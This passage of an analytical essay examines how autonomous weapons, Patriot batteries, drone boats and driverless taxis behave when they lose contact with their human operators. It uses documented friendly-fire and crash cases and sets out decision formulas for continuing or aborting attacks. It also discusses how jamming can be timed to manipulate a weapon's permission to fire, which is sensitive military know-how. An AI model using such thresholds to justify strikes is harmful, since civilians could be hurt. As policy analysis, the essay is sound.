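| Move to another area or return | Yes | Only with another way to find its position |
| Relay data | Only over a link the jammer doesn't cover | Only over a link the jammer doesn't cover |

None of these functions damages the depot. But a drone that has found it can fly out of the jammed area and report its position, and artillery can then fire shells that need no link. The jammer protects moving targets much better than fixed ones, because a truck, unlike a depot, will probably have moved ten minutes later.

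Oktenli would also let a jammed weapon attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. The jammer is an obvious candidate because its transmissions reveal its position, much as a radar's do to the Harpy. Protecting an area by jamming would then be dangerous for the jammer's crew. The rule would be reckless in a city, where the transmitter may stand next to a block of flats. The enemy could also lure weapons away with cheap decoy transmitters.

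Extending a sanctuary is also expensive. Beskrestnov estimates that blocking Starlink over about 20 square kilometres costs $1.5 million. At that rate, covering a strip 1,000 kilometres long and 10 wide would take 500 systems and $750 million, while protecting a single headquarters might take only one system. An enemy can save money by jamming intermittently, which is particularly dangerous if a weapon regains its permissions as soon as the signal returns.

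For an attack drone, restraint often means a delay or a missed target, which a commander may be able to accept near civilians. Restraint is much harder to accept for a gun that defends a ship against missiles. The gun can keep tracking an incoming missile without permission to fire, but the missile will hit the ship within seconds.

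## Air defence batteries that lose contact with headquarters

A missile battery on land can face the same problem as a ship's gun, but it usually protects other people as well as its own crew. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American system in which each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, and a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. A missing link to headquarters contributed to the first incident, but everyone was in contact during the last.

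### What the network provides

A battery's radar measures where an object is and how it is moving, but this often isn't enough to tell whose it is. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the battery normally gets help from a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries, and from an Air Force authority above it, which gives permission to fire. Radar planes known as AWACS also track friendly aircraft, and their crews could, in theory, tell a battery to hold fire.

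| What the network supplies | What the battery has without it |
|---|---|
| Tracks from other radars | Tracks from its own radar |
| Current identification codes and news of friendly flights | Codes the crew has already loaded |
| Orders to fire or hold fire | Standing rules, such as a right to self-defence |

The codes are for identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which the battery sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer, so silence is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

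Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the battery doesn't fire until the operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more friendly aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That advice changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

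### The cost of holding fire

In 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired back. According to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), an AWACS plane had labelled the jet friendly, so information from the network can be wrong too.

Suppose a crew thinks there is a probability *p* that a track is a missile. If it is one and the crew holds fire, *m* people die. If it is a friendly aircraft and the crew fires, *a* people die. Firing costs fewer lives on average when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means

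*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

If a target could be either a two-seat jet or a missile that would kill ten people, firing is expected to save lives only when the probability *p* that it is the missile exceeds 17%. If the aircraft could instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, the threshold is 95%. Both figures assume that the battery never misses and that all lives count equally. Losing the network doesn't change the threshold, but it leaves the crew with a much worse estimate of *p*.

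In Iraq, almost everything in the air was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot batteries were defending. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly stopped them all. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, which were only about one in 20,000 coalition flights but 18% of the 11 engagements. So even a very low error rate per flight can make a large share of engagements mistaken.

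### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Royal Air Force Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres), when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

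The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. A heartbeat timer would not have helped, because the crew already knew it lacked a direct link.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several separate problems:

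- **Misclassification.** The Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. It was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry wanted a narrower definition, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shot.
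- **Communication.** With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.
- **Training.** The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Had it waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions for flying without IFF.

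The inquiry thought the battery's poor communication links might also have made it harder to get the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery hadn't loaded these codes. But even with them, it would have got no reply from the Tornado if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, with a better link the crew could have learned that the other Tornado's IFF was working and that the pair was following the published rules for the airspace. Knowing this would have given the crew a reason to override the computer.

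The inquiry found that a working IFF would have prevented the shot and that better communications would probably have helped. The lack of contact with headquarters seems to have removed a chance to catch the mistake, which began with the computer's broad definition and the silent transponder.

US Central Command emphasized the transponder more. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful to designers because it also explains why a broken transponder was enough to cause a shootdown.

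### The American F-16, 24 March 2003

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles (48 kilometres) south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be the enemy's.

The battery may have been preparing to fire, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, but Patriot radars had also locked on to other friendly aircraft without shooting at them. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, reported that aircrews caught in a radar lock made frantic calls to AWACS planes to get the battery to break it. But MIT Technology Review reports that the batteries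 had little or no contact with AWACS, so a pilot couldn't count on the message reaching the battery in time.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to correct a mistake. The account is short and gives no source, and no official inquiry into the incident appears to be public, so it remains unknown what the battery's display showed, whom the crew could reach and how long anyone had to decide.

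The incident shows that an anti-radiation missile can hit a battery without killing anyone. In the formula above, *m* may be close to zero for the battery, especially if its crew is under cover. The soldiers it protects may still be killed later if a ballistic missile arrives while the radar is out of action.

### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. Hawley says they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

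On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile. The command centre for the batteries also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile heading for its position and the troops it was defending, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two Patriot missiles then destroyed the aircraft and killed White.

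According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says the tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The first available launcher fired because the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley's version fits Central Command's account that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that the crews broke the procedure for doing so. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC report, quotes that account. Standby was meant to give people time to think, but returning a launcher to ready removed the last barrier to firing.

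According to his father, White radioed that he had seen the launches, and the missiles hit less than ten seconds later. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair. Ten seconds is very little time to realise that an order has been misunderstood and reverse it. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

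Nobody has publicly settled what the radars detected. Central Command said the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then looked for a target and found White's aircraft. Either account is a reason to improve classification. If Hawley is right, the interceptor also needs to recognise when its assigned target isn't there.

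The two batteries and the command centre were all in contact during this incident, so a lost link doesn't explain it. Each one's reports made the others more confident. Suppose an officer gives a track a 10% chance of being a missile, and a battery is nine times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent report raises it to 90%. But if both batteries would make the same mistake for the same reason, the second report leaves the chance at 50%.

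### What the Defense Science Board found

The board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks rather than for skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing the IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

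Besides broken links, it criticises the network for lacking many connections and the software needed to combine different radars' tracks. Restoring a battery's link to its headquarters would therefore have given it only the information headquarters had, which was sometimes little more than the battery already had.

In a similar accident on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One aircraft was lost, though both of its crew survived, and the other narrowly escaped. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that Link 16, a military network for sharing tracks, had been dropping in and out.

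In its short public summary, reproduced in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy doesn't mention the link. It blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the full 152-page investigation also found a pattern of failed equipment. An intermittent link can be harder to handle than a dead one, because a crew may not notice that some of its information is out of date.

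### The operator as a fallback

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls a person who must approve every shot a "natural fail-safe", because they can stop a faulty weapon before it does more damage. The possible damage depends partly on how long it takes to correct the fault. If a battery in automatic mode fired a missile at a wrong target every ten seconds and its crew took a minute to notice, it would fire about six missiles in that time.

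Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that this human fail-safe is absent when communications are denied. That is true of a drone whose operator is far away, but a Patriot crew is still at the controls after losing contact with headquarters. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to refuse, but it had no information that the computer didn't already have. Operators who see only the computer's conclusion have little reason to reject it.

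Training can supply some of those reasons. A crew might know that Iraq was unlikely to have a particular missile, or that friendly aircraft descend over that spot every night. But this knowledge helps only if the crew is paying attention. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the 2003 incidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at such monitoring, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

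The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Giving people more control doesn't fully solve the problem. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) attributes the shootdown to commanders overloaded by several threats at once, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. Hawley also accepts that a large missile salvo could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every shot.

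After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed specific permission for every engagement, so a battery that lost contact would have had to hold fire whatever was approaching. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The rule prevented further mistakes, but its risks were never tested during the war, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

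## Why a safe default is hard to specify

The Air Force's default rule for Patriot batteries put the safety of friendly pilots ahead of that of troops on the ground. Designers of cars, boats and drones must also decide whom a default protects. In three recent cases, stopping or pulling over injured somebody or created a danger, even though stopping looks like the obvious choice.

### Boats that stopped and a boat that didn't

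In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The boats were using Lattice, software from the American defence company Anduril. The idle boats were a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews were still towing them ashore at 9 a.m. the next day.

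Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril responded to the press coverage that several boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*).

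Idling is a reasonable fallback for a boat that can't accept its instructions, because a boat without power won't ram anything, but it can still be in the way. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, describes a separate test off California that July in which a drone boat stalled and another smashed into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. That stall was a malfunction, but a boat that had idled on purpose would have been just as easy to hit.

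A default of keeping away from other boats can also cause accidents. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a June 2025 test in which a towboat was pulling a drone boat out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. He escaped without serious injury.

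The 80-metre rule makes sense in open water, but a boat on a short rope can't obey it. The rule probably explains why the drone suddenly sped away. Why it then turned back towards the capsized towboat remains unclear.

Besides the time a person needs to correct a fault, Scharre argues, the possible damage depends on the machine's task and its surroundings.

The fallback can vary with location, as DroneUp's does between the two halves of a delivery. This works for places the designer has considered, as long as the machine can determine its position reliably. It wouldn't have helped the towed boat, because the problem was the rope rather than the boat's location.

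### The Cruise crash and the wrong diagnosis

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what the taxi did.

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi was travelling at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
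| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It began pulling over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while it was still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip made the software slow the taxi down |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

She survived. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

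The taxi was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a fallback designed to make it safer. Its software could also have kept it where it was, but it had classified the crash as a side impact. According to Carrier Management (2024), engineers at the consultancy Exponent found three errors behind the decision to keep moving. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and had the taxi's location wrong. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

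Making the fallback depend on the cause created a new way to fail, because the software could get the cause wrong. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff after a collision. Here, they could have connected with about three more seconds, though they would have needed longer to understand what had happened.

Designers can sometimes choose a default without knowing the cause of a failure. After a low-speed crash in a city, it is tolerable for a car to stay put for a few seconds whether it has hit a van or a person, even though this exposes it to traffic from behind. A fixed-wing drone can't stop and wait because it has to keep flying. If it has also lost its communication link, waiting for remote advice may be pointless.

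Koopman suggests that Cruise may have had its taxi pull over so quickly because the company had been intensely criticized when earlier taxis became stranded and blocked traffic. This is speculation, but it fits the conflict between drivers behind a stopped taxi, who want it out of the lane, and a person trapped underneath, who needs it to stay still.

Interests also conflict when a weapon loses its link. Its crew wants a hit, and doesn't want the weapon to fly home and reveal their position. Its engineers don't want the enemy to recover it intact. People below want neither an explosion nor an unexploded warhead on the ground, and a neighbouring country doesn't want it to land on its territory. A ditching point in an empty field may satisfy nearly all of them. If no such field is within range, somebody has to decide whose safety comes first, and the people on the ground usually have no say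 in how the weapon is set.

### When a whole fleet stops together

A default that works for one machine can fail when hundreds use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm its choice.

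Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

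A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait if 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are queuing and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

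The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching staff, though Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Axios also raises the possibility that hundreds of stopped taxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Some of the taxis were blocking each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

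Waymo eventually paused its service, ordered the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, which should shorten the queue of requests for human help. But a car that asks for help less often will sometimes go when a person would have told it to wait, so the company has to decide how many such mistakes to accept in exchange for a shorter queue.

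Scharre warns that a fault in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type, so large numbers could attack the wrong targets at once.

In *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) plan routes for a fleet of survey drones that can't communicate until they get home. If every drone takes the best route, the enemy may disable them all there. The paper therefore considers giving each drone a different route past all the survey points, even though most of these routes are worse.

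Suppose five drones each have an 80% chance of returning. If each surveys a fifth of the area, all five have to return, which happens 33% of the time. If each surveys the whole area and their losses are independent, at least one returns 99.97% of the time. But if they share a route where a jammer stops either all of them or none, that chance drops to 80%. Surveying the whole area takes longer routes, which would reduce each drone's chance of returning, but if losses are independent, that chance could fall a lot and at least one drone would still probably return.

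Designers could vary fallbacks in the same way, for instance by giving drones different timeouts and holding points. But like random fallbacks, this makes each drone less predictable.

### Who needs to predict the fallback

Air traffic controllers want a drone that has lost its link to follow a published route, but an enemy who knows the route can wait along it. This problem is easier to reduce than the others because a crew can choose the fallback separately for each flight and tell only its own side, much as the crew of a Shadow drone enters a ditching point before launch. If the crew picks one of four holding points at random and the enemy can cover only one, the enemy will pick the right one on about one flight in four. A captured drone would reveal only that flight's plan.

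Sharing a drone's lost-link flight plan in advance suits a few large aircraft whose controllers can read the plan. An army that launches thousands of small drones a day would struggle to get every plan to every nearby unit. Sharing plans also doesn't help civilians, because an army can't warn them where a drone will come down without warning the enemy too.

### A rule for when to continue

Suppose a weapon has lost its operator but its sensor still shows something that may be the target. Let *p* be the probability that it is the right target, *V* the value of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one, both in the same units. If aborting counts as zero, the same comparison as for the Patriot crew gives a threshold. The weapon should continue only if

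*p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*).

If a wrong strike does as much harm as a correct one does good, the weapon should continue only when *p*, the probability that the strike would be correct, exceeds 50%. The threshold rises to about 95% if a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm.

The rule shows where interests conflict. Suppose a crew thinks *H* equals *V*, while people in a nearby village think *H* is 20 times *V*. Whenever *p* is between 50% and 95%, the crew will want the weapon to continue and the villagers will want it to abort, even if they agree on all the facts.

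The rule also shows why one time limit can't suit every place. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, it gives the longest time for which the tracker can lose sight of the vehicle before the weapon should no longer attack the vehicle nearest the predicted position.

| Similar vehicles per square kilometre | Longest gap if *H* = *V* | Longest gap if *H* = 20*V* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 s | 6.6 s |
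| 200 | 9.4 s | 2.0 s |
| 2,000 | 2.9 s | None |

A tracker that gave up after 10 seconds would stay within the limit in only one of these six cases.

Using the rule in a real weapon would be much harder. Someone would have to measure the value of destroying a truck and the harm of killing a family in the same units. The software would also need an accurate estimate of *p*, which a tracker's confidence score does not provide. With a 95% threshold, software that reports 97% when the true probability is 80% will continue when it should abort.

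Aborting isn't always free, either. If it does harm *A*, for example because the drone crashes on a road, continuing only requires *pV* − (1 − *p*)*H* to exceed −*A*, so the threshold falls to

*p* > (*H* − *A*) / (*V* + *H*).

If *H* equals *V* and *A* is half as large, the weapon should continue whenever *p* exceeds 25%. A designer who assumes that aborting is harmless will make the weapon abort too often. But *A* should include only the harm that aborting causes. *V* already includes the lost chance to hit the target, and a commander who also counted it in *A* could justify almost any attack.

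### Doubt about civilians

Under the law of war, military value cannot outweigh doubt about whether a target is civilian. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about their status. A similar presumption covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The decision rule can conflict sharply with this presumption. Suppose a rocket launcher is about to fire on a city, and the benefit of destroying it is ten times the harm of mistakenly hitting an ordinary lorry. The threshold is then 9%, so the rule would permit an attack on a vehicle that was almost ten times as likely to be a lorry as a launcher. Under the presumption, a vehicle that is probably civilian is not a lawful target, however important the launcher would be.

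Legal rules such as Article 57 require an attacker to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but only harm to people around a target already identified as military. Military advantage can't offset doubt about the target itself.

Still, the presumption can't require complete certainty, which attackers in war almost never have. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The protocol gives no percentage for how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption.

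One way to combine the two is to treat the law as a minimum, so that the weapon may continue only if *p* exceeds both a legal floor and *H*/(*V* + *H*). If the floor were 90%, *p* would have to exceed 90% for the rocket launcher and 95% where a wrong strike was 20 times worse. The calculation could make the weapon more cautious than the law requires, but never less. However, software needs a number for the floor, and a programmer has to choose it in advance because the treaty doesn't give one and the software can't judge doubt case by case as a human commander can.

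### Encoding the commander's intent

Armies use a commander's intent to guide subordinates who lose contact. It states the result the commander wants and the key tasks for achieving it, so that soldiers can adapt when their original orders no longer fit. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent instead of relying on constant control or a rigid plan.

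Corbett imagines reconnaissance drones looking for items on a ranked list of enemy equipment when jamming cuts them off. Each drone then carries out its stored tasks:

1. It flies in turn to the areas where planners expect to find the targets.
2. It scans its video for objects on the list.
3. It estimates an object's coordinates, using motion sensors and a map of its surroundings if satellite navigation has failed.
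4. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can send the coordinates.

The drone leaves the attack to artillery, and the operator can give it a new task. This is much more useful than hovering until the battery runs out. But flying towards the operator, like returning home, can lead the enemy to the crew. A moving target may also be gone before the drone regains contact.

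Corbett acknowledges that some key tasks are hard to turn into machine instructions and that little of the research on translating written intent focuses on the military. He says that the necessary technologies exist but that no military drone combines them. In his example the drone never fires, and he leaves the use of lethal force to existing policy.

The drone in this example is, in effect, given a longer set of orders. A soldier who understands the purpose of a mission can notice that a listed task has become pointless or cruel. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems lack this ability to step outside their instructions. That point is weaker now because AI has become far better at interpreting situations that nobody described to it in advance. But a weapon that improvises is harder for its own side to predict, and an operator without a link can't correct a bad improvisation.

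QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs essay, goes further than Corbett by including attacks. It calls on commanders to specify permitted and prohibited actions, boundaries, time limits, targets and conditions for aborting. For example, a commander might let the weapons strike armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

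Requiring confirmation before a strike within 500 metres of a hospital or school is a much better instruction than "continue" or "abort", because it takes the surroundings into account. Its effect still depends on the link and the position fix. Without a link, the drone can't get confirmation, so each 500-metre circle becomes a no-strike zone of 0.79 square kilometres. If a city has three hospitals or schools per square kilometre, scattered at random, these zones cover about 91% of it. That may be the right result for civilians, but the commander should expect it.

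Losing the position fix is more dangerous. With the same speed error as in the earlier drift example, a drone's estimated position will be 500 metres off after about four minutes, so it could attack beside a school while its software places it outside the circle. A partial remedy, from Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute, is to list the evidence required for each type of action. Navigation could continue with a rough position, while an attack would need a recent target identification and a position accurate enough to apply the 500-metre rule. This wouldn't catch a spoofed position that passed the software's checks.

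The commander in the Foreign Affairs essay must also specify what the drone should do in conditions nobody anticipated. The drone still needs a fixed fallback for those conditions, and choosing one raises the same problems. Encoding intent is worthwhile because the drone should need that fallback less often, although each added instruction gives testers more combinations to check.

According to the essay, the US military has no joint doctrine for formations of autonomous weapons and has not asked any major command to write one. Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, while Ukrainian units update their drones' software every two weeks. The essay suggests letting regional commanders issue provisional guidance for units to test. This would be faster but could leave neighbouring forces with different fallbacks for the same drone.

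## Restoring authority and testing the fallback

A weapon that stops its attack because of jamming may get a clear signal again a few seconds later, so its designers need a rule for when it may attack again. That rule matters as much as the one for stopping, because an enemy can also choose when to switch the jammer off.

### Getting permission back

Most thermostats leave a gap between the temperatures at which they switch the heating on and off, for example 19°C and 21°C. Engineers call this hysteresis. If a thermostat switched the heating on and off at exactly 20°C, tiny changes in temperature would make the boiler start and stop all day.

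Burak Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute proposes something similar for engagement authority, a weapon's permission to attack without new human input. A weapon should lose this authority as soon as a necessary condition fails, but regain it slowly. If one threshold governed both changes, a flickering signal could cause "permission flapping", in which the weapon repeatedly gains and loses the right to attack. The proposal has four parts:

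1. For each type of action, designers list the evidence that has to be current, and lawyers and commanders review the list before anyone uses the weapon.
2. A failed condition removes the permission at once. To get it back, the weapon needs evidence that lasts, independent confirmation, fresh input from the operator, or some combination of these.
3. A restored permission is valid only for the evidence that earned it. If the target track or the software version changes, the permission lapses.
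4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for instance with interference that switches on and off, and record what the weapon was allowed to do at each moment.

Suppose a weapon is meant to receive one heartbeat a second and loses its authority whenever one is missing. An enemy jams the link but leaves it clear for 2 seconds in every 10. If the first good heartbeat restores authority, the weapon regains it six times a minute. Requiring 15 clean seconds in a row would prevent the weapon from regaining authority during this jamming.

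Under the 15-second rule, an enemy can keep the weapon from attacking by jamming for only one second in every 15, because the link is never clean for more than 14 seconds at a time. A more tolerant rule would restore authority when the latest heartbeat and at least 17 of the 19 before it have arrived.

The table compares how much of the time each rule lets the weapon attack. The last column uses the bursty link, with outages averaging five seconds, from the section on timeouts.

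| Rule for restoring authority | Jammed 8 s in every 10 | Jammed 1 s in every 15 | Bursty link, no jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good heartbeat | 20% | 93% | 80% |
| 15 clean seconds in a row | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| 18 of the last 20 heartbeats | 0% | 93% | 45% |

Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and that slow recovery stops an enemy from using it to control when a weapon may fire. That is right, but a strict rule also lets the enemy stop the weapon from firing at all with little jamming. Under the tolerant rule, the enemy would have to jam for three seconds in every 20, more than twice as much as under the strict rule. On an ordinary bad link, both slow rules cut the weapon's useful time roughly in half.

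Waiting also doesn't help against a steady false signal, since a spoofed position can look clean for 15 seconds. Checking the signal against other sources is a better defence, but only if those sources are independent. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety argument relied on combining several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. If the sensors are miscalibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors instead of cancelling them.

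By the time a system regains its link, its task may no longer make sense. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot that puts down a mug because its next movement would enter a restricted area. Before it proposes another action, it has to check whether the area is clear, whether the mug is stable and what remains of its goal. A weapon that regains its link needs to check at least as much, including whether the vehicle in front of it is the one its operator approved as a target.

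The evidence for Oktenli's own designs comes from simulation. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports 250 runs of a drone control system in a web browser, with problems such as spoofing and lost radio contact. The system detected a collapse in sensor reliability in under 200 milliseconds, but this was measured on a simulated clock, so it doesn't show how fast real hardware would react. A related design, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), had been through 350 simulated runs by March 2026, when the physical rover was still incomplete.

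### When a defender has no time to wait

If a ship detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds before it hits. Suppose the ship's gun loses its authority to fire when the missile appears and needs 15 consecutive seconds without jamming to regain it. That would leave at most five seconds to fire, and a second short burst of jamming would use up that time too.

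Designers can avoid some of this by choosing what the gun's authority to fire depends on. If the ship's own radar supplies all the evidence, the gun doesn't have to stop firing when the link to headquarters is jammed. But a battery that fires based on its own radar can also shoot down a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

Oktenli accepts that no single recovery time suits every weapon. A short-range defence system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians, so the requirement should specify how designers choose the rule rather than set a fixed time. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest choice to each programme, where pressure to keep the weapon firing may be strongest.

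The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that more than about seven seconds brings little further benefit. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

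Five seconds helps only if the person has the right information. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute. ARI calls time necessary but insufficient, and also asks for training and for displays that show why the machine made its recommendation. The rule would also need to cover lost links, since a person can't use the five seconds if the request never arrives.

### Orders that arrive late

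When a jammed link clears, old messages may come through with the new ones. If an operator approves an attack on a truck but the order sits in a buffer for 20 seconds, a truck travelling at 15 metres a second will have moved 300 metres when the drone receives it, and may have stopped beside a bus.

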